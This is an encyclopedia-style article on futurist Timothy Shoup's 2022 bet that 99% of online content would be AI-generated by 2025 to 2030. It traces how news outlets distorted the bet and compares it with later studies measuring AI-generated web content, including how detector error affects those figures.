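# Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies

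## Shoup's career and the institute

Timothy Shoup worked at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS), a Danish think tank, in early 2022. Writers on artificial intelligence cite Shoup for one remark, a bet that 99% to 99.9% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025 to 2030 in a scenario where GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, "gets loose".

### The documented career

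The evidence that Shoup worked at CIFS comes from Sofie Hvitved, who quoted him in *What if 99% of the metaverse is made by AI?* (February 2022) and introduced him as "my colleague from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies". There is little reason to doubt this, since Hvitved worked at the institute and the article appeared on its website and in its magazine, SCENARIO. The article places Shoup at the institute in February 2022 but gives neither his job title nor his starting date. Hvitved's field is media and technology, according to the institute's profile page *Sofie Hvitved*, but the fact that the two talked about AI does not show that they worked in the same team.

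Shoup does not appear on the staff lists that accompany two of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' profiles, *Toke Hanghøj* and *Hannes Taube*. The first list has 55 people, including associated partners, fellows, advisers and office staff, and the second has 61.

Neither list is dated or mentions former staff, so they cannot show when or why Shoup left CIFS. Shoup's absence is not unusual either, since six of the people listed beside Hanghøj's profile are missing from the list beside Taube's, which has twelve names of its own. *Using the future*, a CIFS report from December 2020, credits nine writers, and Shoup is not among them. This does not help to date Shoup's arrival, because many people work at a think tank without writing for a given report.

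The sources that link Shoup to CIFS do not document Shoup's education, earlier jobs, exact position, projects, talks or later work. Writers who repeated the remark did not add this background; Tablet's *post human economy*, for example, identifies Shoup only by the institute. Older staff pages, magazine credits or Danish newspapers may well contain more, so the gaps are not evidence that Shoup did little else.

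### The institute

Thorkil Kristensen, an economist and former Danish finance minister, founded CIFS in 1969, just after eight years as the first Secretary-General of the OECD. Danish companies and public bodies helped found it because they wanted a better basis for their decisions. Kristensen led the institute, with one short break, until 1988. Daria Krivonos has been chief executive since 2018 and held the post when Hvitved quoted Shoup.

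The institute is a non-profit, but it is also a consultancy of sorts. The World Economic Forum's *Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies*, a short organisational profile, describes it as a think tank, a global adviser and a membership organisation, with methods ranging from statistical analysis to the study of "more subjective emotional factors". CIFS presents itself, in *The Institute*, as independent of commercial and political interests. In practice, this means that it governs itself and puts all its profits into research and non-profit work, not that it stands apart from business, since it has clients.

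CIFS's advisory projects follow the institute's own method, set out in *Copenhagen Frame*. Client and advisers first agree on the project's framework, including its design principles and a statement of vision. They then look at what is changing and what is uncertain, question the client's existing assumptions, plan for several alternative scenarios and connect the results to the organisation's strategy. *Simon Fuglsang Østergaard*, the institute's profile of one of Shoup's colleagues, describes an adviser who joined in 2016 and has since led or taken part in many such projects for Danish and foreign clients, using scenario planning and trend analysis. Whether Shoup did the same kind of work is unknown.

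CIFS also publishes the magazine FARSIGHT, which Morten Grønborg founded as SCENARIO in 2010. In an interview for Totally Dublin's *Magnified* (2018), he said the institute aimed to give decision-makers an unbiased view of how the world could develop. By 2020 the magazine was a quarterly. In the podcast that accompanies Watson's *Exploring the future with Scenario magazine* (2020), its editorial manager, Casper Skovgaard Petersen, explained how the institute's futurists take apart dominant narratives about the future and how the editors use the same techniques in making the magazine. According to the institute's *Futures Membership*, members receive four issues of the magazine a year and digital access to more than 75 reports, magazines and other publications.

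Some of this work is meant for a wider public than managers and officials. The institute records narrated articles and interviews, which it lists in *Podcasts*. Its staff also give talks, and Hvitved is an experienced keynote speaker. For the *Futures Barometer 2025* (2025), CIFS worked with the polling company Epinion to ask Danes about their hopes and worries for themselves and for society. CIFS reasoned that people's images of the future, hopeful or gloomy, shape their decisions, and that researchers know very little about which images the public holds.

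### Foresight, scenarios and forecasts

The institute calls its discipline foresight. *Foresight* defines this as an effort to open people up to alternative plausible futures and the forces that shape them, and states that it "is not about predicting the future." *Using the future* bases this approach on the premises that many futures are possible and that choices made today influence which of them comes about. The purpose is to make better decisions now. A company that has thought through four different markets for its product may choose a more robust plan than one that has prepared for a single market, even if none of the four develops as described.

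The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies declines to predict because, it argues, classical planning assumes a predictable environment, and conventional models can go badly wrong after small shifts in their underlying assumptions. Stories and qualitative scenarios let planners consider changes for which they have no data. However, they are harder to score than a forecaster's record of probabilities, because the method does not count a scenario as wrong if it never happens.

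The institute treats the future as only partly open. Its researchers assume that megatrends, long-term developments such as globalisation and economic growth, will continue with relative certainty and explain part of what is coming. The institute also does some conventional forecasting as the Danish partner in Euroconstruct, a network that forecasts building activity in 19 European countries. Because it does both foresight and forecasting, it is especially important to know which of them a given statement belongs to.

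The glossary in *Using the future* distinguishes forecasting from scenarios. Forecasting means making probabilistic statements about the future from past and present data, as meteorologists do. A scenario describes one plausible future among several. Futurists usually build scenarios by picking two critical uncertainties, giving each two opposite outcomes and crossing them in a grid. Each of the four squares becomes a scenario, which they fill out through analysis and storytelling. Because there are always competing scenarios, none can serve as a prediction.

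The same report uses driverless buses to illustrate foresight. Suppose a city's planners are unsure whether public or private operators will run the buses, and whether passengers will accept sharing small vehicles with strangers. Combining the possible answers gives four scenarios. In one, private fleets pick up several strangers along similar routes, and the distinction between public and private transport breaks down. The planners can ask what roads, digital systems and skills such a city would need without believing that the scenario is likely. To make a forecast, they would have to give a figure, such as a 20% chance that half the city's bus routes will be driverless by 2035.

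A conditional forecast stands between these two. It states what will happen if some condition is met, and leaves open how likely the condition is. The planners might say that if the city licenses driverless buses by 2030, there is a 90% chance that half the routes will be driverless by 2035. That sounds bold, but it does not yet reveal what they expect. To get from the conditional figure to an overall probability they need two more numbers, the chance of the condition and the chance of the outcome without it:

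P(outcome) = P(outcome if condition) × P(condition) + P(outcome if no condition) × P(no condition)

If the planners give early licensing a 20% chance, and give the buses only a 5% chance of reaching half the routes in time without it, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 22%. If they instead give early licensing an 80% chance, the overall probability is 73%, even though the 90% claim is the same. Repeating the 90% without the condition therefore changes the forecast, perhaps by a great deal. The condition also matters when checking the forecast, because a lack of driverless buses in 2035 does not count against the planners if the city grants no licence by 2030.

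Futurists regularly consider extreme futures. They use the term "wild card" for an event with a small probability and a large impact, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis, and CIFS recommends using wild cards to test whether a strategy would survive them. A futurist who describes a drastic outcome may think it likely or may be offering it as a test. Readers cannot tell which from the description, even if it includes a number, unless the futurist also says how probable the scenario is.

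## The 2022 forecast and how it was retold

The only known source for Shoup's forecast is two sentences in Hvitved's article of 24 February 2022. She was writing about the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds where many technology companies then expected people to work and play.

### Hvitved's article

Hvitved had been to the 2021 Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Ivan Nikitin, director of the virtual-world platform Sensorium Galaxy, claimed there that general AI, rather than people, might create the metaverse. His claim made her wonder how much of the internet, and eventually of the metaverse, AI would produce.

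Before reporting a percentage, Hvitved warned that trying to forecast a particular one would be "a futile exercise", though it "puts the issue into perspective". She added that she and her colleagues always work with different scenarios. It is therefore fair to read the figure as an aid to thinking about scale.

Hvitved quotes Shoup directly only in the first of the two sentences, where he states that "in the scenario where GPT-3 'gets loose ...". The second sentence paraphrases his bet for this scenario, which was an AI-generated share of between 99% and 99.9% by 2025 to 2030. Shoup may have put it differently, or added qualifications that she left out. Hvitved agrees with the statement about an unrecognisable internet but does not explicitly endorse the bet.

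The remark is probably a little older than the article. Hvitved writes that OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E "earlier this year". OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021, so she seems to have written the text in the last two months of that year. If so, Shoup made the remark about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry had used a language model.

The rest of the argument is Hvitved's. She pointed out that AI models were growing and moving into new kinds of content. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and the newer Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many. Another OpenAI model, Codex, turned plain language into computer code. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had built Codex into its programming tool Copilot and said the tool helped programmers write up to 30% of their code.

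Hvitved expected the mass of automated content to make the internet harder to navigate. She worried about deepfakes and misinformation in the metaverse, but also thought AI could build ethical rules into it. She also asked what would happen once developers trained later models on flawed, machine-made content.

These are good reasons to expect much more AI-generated content, but they do not establish the 99% figure. To calculate it, Hvitved or Shoup would have had to estimate how much people would keep publishing, how much the models would add and how much of that websites would remove. The article contains no such estimate, so the figure is an expert's guess.

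### What the forecast leaves open

The biggest gap is the condition. Neither Shoup nor Hvitved explains what it would mean for GPT-3 to "get loose", and at least three readings fit:

- **A leak or release.** OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gave developers access through an interface. The model would get loose if someone published its files, which take up about 350 gigabytes, and anyone with the right hardware could then run a copy free of OpenAI's rules.
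- **General use.** GPT-3, or models like it, would become an everyday tool that companies and private people use to fill websites.
- **Unsupervised publishing.** Someone would connect the model to software that lets it post continuously, without a person asking for each piece.

The article does not make clear which of these Shoup meant, and whether the forecast applies depends on the answer. If he meant a leak of GPT-3 itself, the 99% forecast does not yet apply, because OpenAI never published the model's files. If he meant general use of such models, the condition was arguably met with ChatGPT. If he meant unsupervised publishing, the answer depends on how much material goes online without a person's involvement, and how much is enough to count.

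In her sentence about the bet, Hvitved also does not specify what the 99% is a percentage of. The context suggests content on the internet, but her headline applies the figure to the metaverse. Even for the internet, she gives no unit. A website with one long human-made film and 99 machine-written captions is 99% AI-generated by number of items, but almost entirely human-made by file size. It is unclear how to classify mixed work, such as a program for which Copilot wrote 30% of the code.

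The range looks narrow, but its two ends are far apart. At 99%, one item in a hundred is human-made, and at 99.9% it is one in a thousand. For the same amount of human work, the upper figure therefore takes about ten times as much AI-generated content as the lower one. If people have made H pages and the AI share is to be s, the number of pages that models must make is:

A = H × s / (1 − s)

The result also depends on whether the share refers to the stock, meaning everything online at a given time, or to the flow of new material. Suppose a web holds 100 pages, all made by people, who add another 10 each year, and nobody deletes anything. After five years there are 150 human-made pages. Models would have to make the following numbers of pages:

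| What the share refers to | Human-made pages | AI pages needed for 99% | AI pages needed for 99.9% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New pages in one year | 10 | 990 | 9,990 |
| All pages after five years | 150 | 14,850 | 149,850 |

To account for 99% of the whole web after five years, models would have to add an average of 2,970 pages a year, three times the 990 needed to account for 99% of new pages. At 990 a year, they would account for only 97% of the whole web after five years, and they would never quite reach 99% because the 100 original pages would still be there. Two people could therefore disagree about whether Shoup was right if one counted only new pages and the other counted the whole web.

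The window "by 2025 to 2030" most naturally means that Shoup expected the change at some point in those years and was unsure when. If so, the forecast cannot be proved wrong before the end of 2030. Another possible reading pairs the figures with the dates, as 99% by 2025 and 99.9% by 2030, in which case the first part is already due.

Finally, Hvitved writes that Shoup "would bet" on the outcome but gives no odds. It is therefore unclear whether Shoup thought the outcome only slightly more likely than not, which is enough to accept an even bet, or was confident enough to offer ten to one. Hvitved also does not report how likely Shoup thought it was that GPT-3 would get loose.

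### The retellings

Several publications repeated the forecast under Shoup's name. The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life* appeared in October 2022, and Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023) followed in August 2023. There are also two undated versions, Gizbot's *99% Of Future Internet Content To Be AI-Generated* and a newsletter item, Venture Daily's *The Scariest Thing about AI Is Its Ability to Spread Misinformation Online*. Their wording differs from Hvitved's and from one another's:

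| Version | Condition | AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hvitved | GPT-3 "gets loose" | 99% to 99.9% | by 2025 to 2030 |
| The Swaddle | in a quotation, but missing from the prediction itself | nearly 99% | by 2025–2026 |
| Tech Newsday, opening | none | 99.9% | by 2030 |
| Tech Newsday, second paragraph | GPT-3 "gets loose" | 99% to 99.9% | by 2025 to 2030 |
| Gizbot | "especially if" such models come into wider use | 99% or more | by 2025 to 2030 |
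| Venture Daily | none | 99% to 99.9% | before 2030, perhaps as soon as 2025 |

The most damaging change is the loss of the condition, which turns a statement about one scenario into a prediction about the world. Gizbot's "especially if" has nearly the same effect. In Hvitved's wording, Shoup makes no forecast for the case where GPT-3 does not get loose, whereas in Gizbot's he expects 99% in any case and thinks it more likely if the models spread. Gizbot also cut the first half of Shoup's quotation, which made his prediction of a "completely unrecognizable" internet unconditional too.

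The Swaddle changed the numbers most. Its figure of "nearly 99%" is just below the bottom of Shoup's range, and its shorter window moves the deadline from the end of 2030 to the end of 2026. Anyone who relies on this version could declare Shoup wrong four years before his original forecast expires.

Tech Newsday opens by saying that "experts" at CIFS predict 99.9%, although Hvitved attributes the bet to one person and the figure is only the top of the range. The institute is not known to have made such a forecast. Its white paper on the metaverse offered four scenarios, which Hvitved's guests discussed at an event described in the institute's *Futures Seminar #5*. Tech Newsday did quote the condition in its next paragraph. But it reported a remark at least eighteen months old in the present tense, and it put Hvitved's point about navigating the internet directly after Shoup's bet, as though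 Shoup had made it.

Some of these changes probably arose because writers worked from one another's articles. Tech Newsday names a piece in the technology magazine Futurism as a source. Venture Daily puts the percentages in quotation marks, which makes Hvitved's paraphrase look like Shoup's own words. Above that item, it cites unnamed experts who predict that AI could generate 90% of online content by 2025, but it doesn't explain how the two forecasts fit together. The versions that name Shoup all repeat one remark, though a reader who sees such numbers in several places may take them for a consensus.

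Similar figures also circulate without Shoup's name. A photo caption in The Star's *AI ‘supercharges’ online disinformation and censorship, report warns* (2023) says that, "by some estimates", AI-generated content could soon make up 99% or more of all information on the internet. The caption gives no forecaster, year or condition. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, credits Gartner, a market research company, and Europol, the EU's police agency, with forecasts of 90–99% by 2030. Those forecasts also include "AI-assisted" content, which makes them much easier to meet, since an article written by a person could count if a model corrected its grammar. Either figure may come from Shoup's remark, but the similarity alone does not prove it.

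### The dead Internet theory

The Swaddle used Shoup's forecast to support the dead Internet theory, the claim that bots and automatically generated content have taken over the internet from people. A January 2021 post on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe made the theory widely known. The poster, using the name IlluminatiPirate, claimed the internet had "died" in 2016 or 2017 and accused the US government of using AI to deceive the world's population.

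The theory includes one claim about what is online and another about who put it there and why. Many people who now use the phrase mean only the first claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken the theory that seriously but that there now seemed to be many Twitter accounts run by language models. He was describing what is online and did not suggest that a government plot was behind it.

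Shoup's remark does not support the conspiracy, since it mentions no government and no plan to deceive anyone. It is weak evidence even for the claim about content. Shoup described what might happen between 2025 and 2030 under a certain condition, whereas IlluminatiPirate claimed that the takeover had already happened, years before GPT-3 existed. The Swaddle reconciled the two by treating the theory as a prophecy that experts were beginning to confirm. But one forecast cannot confirm another, and Shoup's shows at most that someone at a think tank took a similar future seriously.

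Writers on the theory also tend to confuse content with traffic. The Swaddle cited the security company Imperva's finding that malicious bots accounted for nearly a quarter of online traffic. Fortune (2026) said in a July headline that the theory was right, after bots had begun making more than half of all requests to websites. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had predicted in March that this would not happen until the end of 2027. According to figures from the security company HUMAN Security that Fortune reported, traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year.

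This is a remarkable change in who uses the web, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the content. Training crawlers, which collect material for AI developers, still made up 67.5% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN Security's figures. A crawler that fetches a human-written article a thousand times adds a thousand requests to the traffic but no new content. Bots can also make up most web traffic without any generative AI. In a study of 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 websites, Imperva attributed 52% of traffic in 2016 to bots, four years before OpenAI released GPT-3.

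## How much online content is AI-generated

Researchers test samples of web pages with AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. These tests classify about half of new English-language articles as AI-generated, and they find AI-generated or AI-edited text in roughly a quarter of all web pages with enough text to test. Both shares are far below the 99% in Shoup's bet.

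### New material

The most quoted estimate comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, which the search marketing firm Graphite published in October 2025. Graphite drew English-language articles dated January 2020 to May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran them in 500-word chunks through an AI detector called Surfer. It counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer attributed more than half of the text to a model.

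By this count, AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024. Çelebi's *Graphite* (2025), an article for the news site Dataconomy, put the AI share of new content at 52%. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that the lead was brief and that the two kinds had been roughly equal since. Both gave the sample size as 65,000 articles, but the company Graphite now gives it as 43,000.

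Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* has since replaced that study. It covers 55,400 articles published up to March 2026 and averages the results of three detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Articles written mainly by AI made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The share was flat over that last year even though the models improved. Graphite suspects that publishers found such articles do badly in search engines, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

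*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered new web pages of every kind, not only articles, and found a lower share. The team drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025, took the oldest archived copy of each page, and tested its longest paragraph if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words. The commercial detector Pangram v3 classed about 35% of the pages from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The paper calls the individual pages it sampled "websites".

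The share also depends heavily on how much AI text a page must contain to count as AI-generated. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, reported that a detector built by the marketing software company Ahrefs found some AI-generated content in 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025. Gandon (2026), in a message to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, quoted the breakdown: 2.5% of the pages were purely AI-generated, 71.7% were mixed and 25.8% were purely human.

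### Everything online

AI-generated pages should make up a smaller share of all existing pages than of new ones, since many existing pages are older than ChatGPT. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages archived in July 2026. They sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, starting in January 2021. Their detector, Open Pangram, scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and they counted any page that scored at least 0.2.

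Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, the same as Dolezal and colleagues found for new pages. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these are not a random selection. The 35% for July 2026 is therefore based on at most 1,500 pages.

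In the largest and newest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had recently been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

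The English figure is more than three times Pew's, although both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues correct for AI text that the detector misses, but this explains little of the gap. Open Pangram caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text in their tests, and correcting for that would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues excluded failed captures and pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which together made up 42% of the archive. They also removed menus and similar material before testing. Pew reports no minimum length. The two teams also set their cut-offs for the detector's score differently.

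*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and two colleagues, 2026) counted whole sites instead. It tested 15 pages per site with the detector Binoculars and counted a site only if most of its prose appeared to be machine-written with little human input. Of the English-language sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% met this standard, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. The figure is a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. It also excludes sites with too few suitable pages, which may differ from the rest.

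### Detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human text (false positives) and misses some AI text (false negatives). If researchers know how often each happens, they can estimate the true share from the share the detector flags:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Graphite tested Surfer on articles from before ChatGPT and found a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Surfer also caught 99.4% of the articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for these error rates lowers the AI share only slightly, from 52% to about 50%, which removes the slim majority in the headline and is close to Graphite's later result.

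False positives matter more when AI text is rare. As He and Govindan calculate, if 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites would be a mistake. They reduced false positives by judging many pages together, and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites archived in 2014. One of their false positives was a site that hosts the Bible, which Binoculars rates as predictable because language models learned the text well in training.

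A detector's error rates on clean test texts may not hold on the open web. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in their test data, but among pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, apparently because site templates confused it. Their statistical model subtracts these errors. The correction is less reliable for non-English pages, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English AI text in tests, and the test data did not cover the languages of more than half of these pages.

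Graphite classified 49.9% of new articles as AI-generated. If the true share were Timothy Shoup's 99%, the detectors would have missed about half of the AI-generated articles. In Graphite's tests on articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each of the three detectors missed less than 2% on average. Those articles came straight from the models, and detectors may do worse when a person has rewritten a draft, but they are very unlikely to miss half of all AI text.

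### Production and use

Most of these studies measure what people and models publish, not what people read, watch or hear. The difference is large in music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported in October that the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be less than half a percent of all streams.

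Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to the company's policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so the share does not prove that listeners reject AI music. In a blind test in a survey for Deezer, 97% of participants could not tell AI songs from a human-made one. In July 2026 the company announced that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. Such deletions keep the AI share of the catalogue below the AI share of uploads.

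On the web, too, AI text is more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a measure of how many links a domain receives and how important the linking domains are. In the top group, roughly 900 domains that include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, which includes many small-business and personal sites, 27.5% did. The share was about 6% on .gov and .edu domains and 29.5% on .com.

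Readers come across a good deal of AI-generated content. Researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could test, they classed 13.6% as mostly AI-written. About two-thirds of the queries returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

Shoup's prediction was about content, so it should be compared with AI's share of uploads and pages. But whether the internet becomes "completely unrecognizable", as Shoup also expected, depends more on what people encounter. A music streaming service could still seem familiar to its users even if 99% of the tracks uploaded to it were AI-generated, as long as it hid nearly all of them.

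### Comparison with the forecast

Measured by the amount of content, a share of 52% is much further from 99% than it may look. At 52% there are about 1.1 AI-generated articles for each human-written one, while 99% would require 99, about 90 times as many.

| Source | What it covers | AI share | AI items per human-made item | Increase in that ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Law | new pages with any AI content, April 2025 | 74.2% | 2.9 | 34-fold |
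| Çelebi | new articles, Graphite's first study | 52% | 1.1 | 91-fold |
| Graphite | new articles, early 2026 | 49.9% | 1.0 | 99-fold |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new pages, mid-2025 | 35% | 0.54 | 180-fold |
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages, August 2026 | 24% | 0.32 | 310-fold |
| He and Govindan | whole sites, January–July 2026 | 20.9% | 0.26 | 370-fold |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% | 0.11 | 890-fold |

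In 2025, the earliest year in Shoup's forecast, the AI-generated share of online content was well below the range he gave. Graphite classified 50.9% of new articles as mainly AI-generated in the last quarter of that year. Even Ahrefs, which counts any page containing some AI text, put the share at about 74%.

The later end of Shoup's range, 2030, has not yet passed. If the share of all pages that are AI-generated keeps rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, as Visokay and colleagues measured, it will be about 60% at the end of 2030. If the number of AI pages per human-made page instead keeps growing about 1.8-fold a year, as their figures imply it has been, the share would reach about 80%. Reaching 99% by then would require that ratio to grow about 3.7-fold every year.

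The plateau Graphite found suggests slower growth. If half of new material is AI-generated, the AI-generated share of all material will approach half but not pass it, unless human-made pages disappear faster. However, Graphite counts only articles, and much of the recent growth may be in other material, such as small-business pages.

These projections cover only text on public pages. Common Crawl captures little from behind paywalls and logins, and none of the web studies measures images or video. Many AI-generated posts or clips on closed platforms could raise the overall share without being counted in any of these studies.

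### Whether GPT-3 got loose

All of this counts against Shoup's forecast only if its condition has come true. If "loose" means in general use, there is a good case that it has. Around half of US adults use chatbots, 24% of them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download capable models and run them without the developer's supervision. For example, He and Govindan built some of their test sites with such models, including OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B. Commercial website builders can now produce a whole blog from a title and a one-sentence summary of each post.

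The case against depends on the narrower readings, which are a leak of GPT-3 itself or unsupervised publishing. The measurements cannot show how much publishing is unsupervised, because detectors estimate whether a model wrote a page, not whether anyone asked for it. The person behind an AI-generated blog or a batch of fraudulent songs may have chosen every item or only started the program.

The broad reading is more useful. A leak of GPT-3 today would add almost nothing to what people can already do with better models, so it is hard to see how it could raise the AI share from a quarter or a half to 99%. Autonomous publishing on a huge scale still could, but anyone defending the forecast would need to say in advance how much of it would count as GPT-3 getting loose. If GPT-3 counts as loose only once AI content dominates the internet, the forecast is true by definition.
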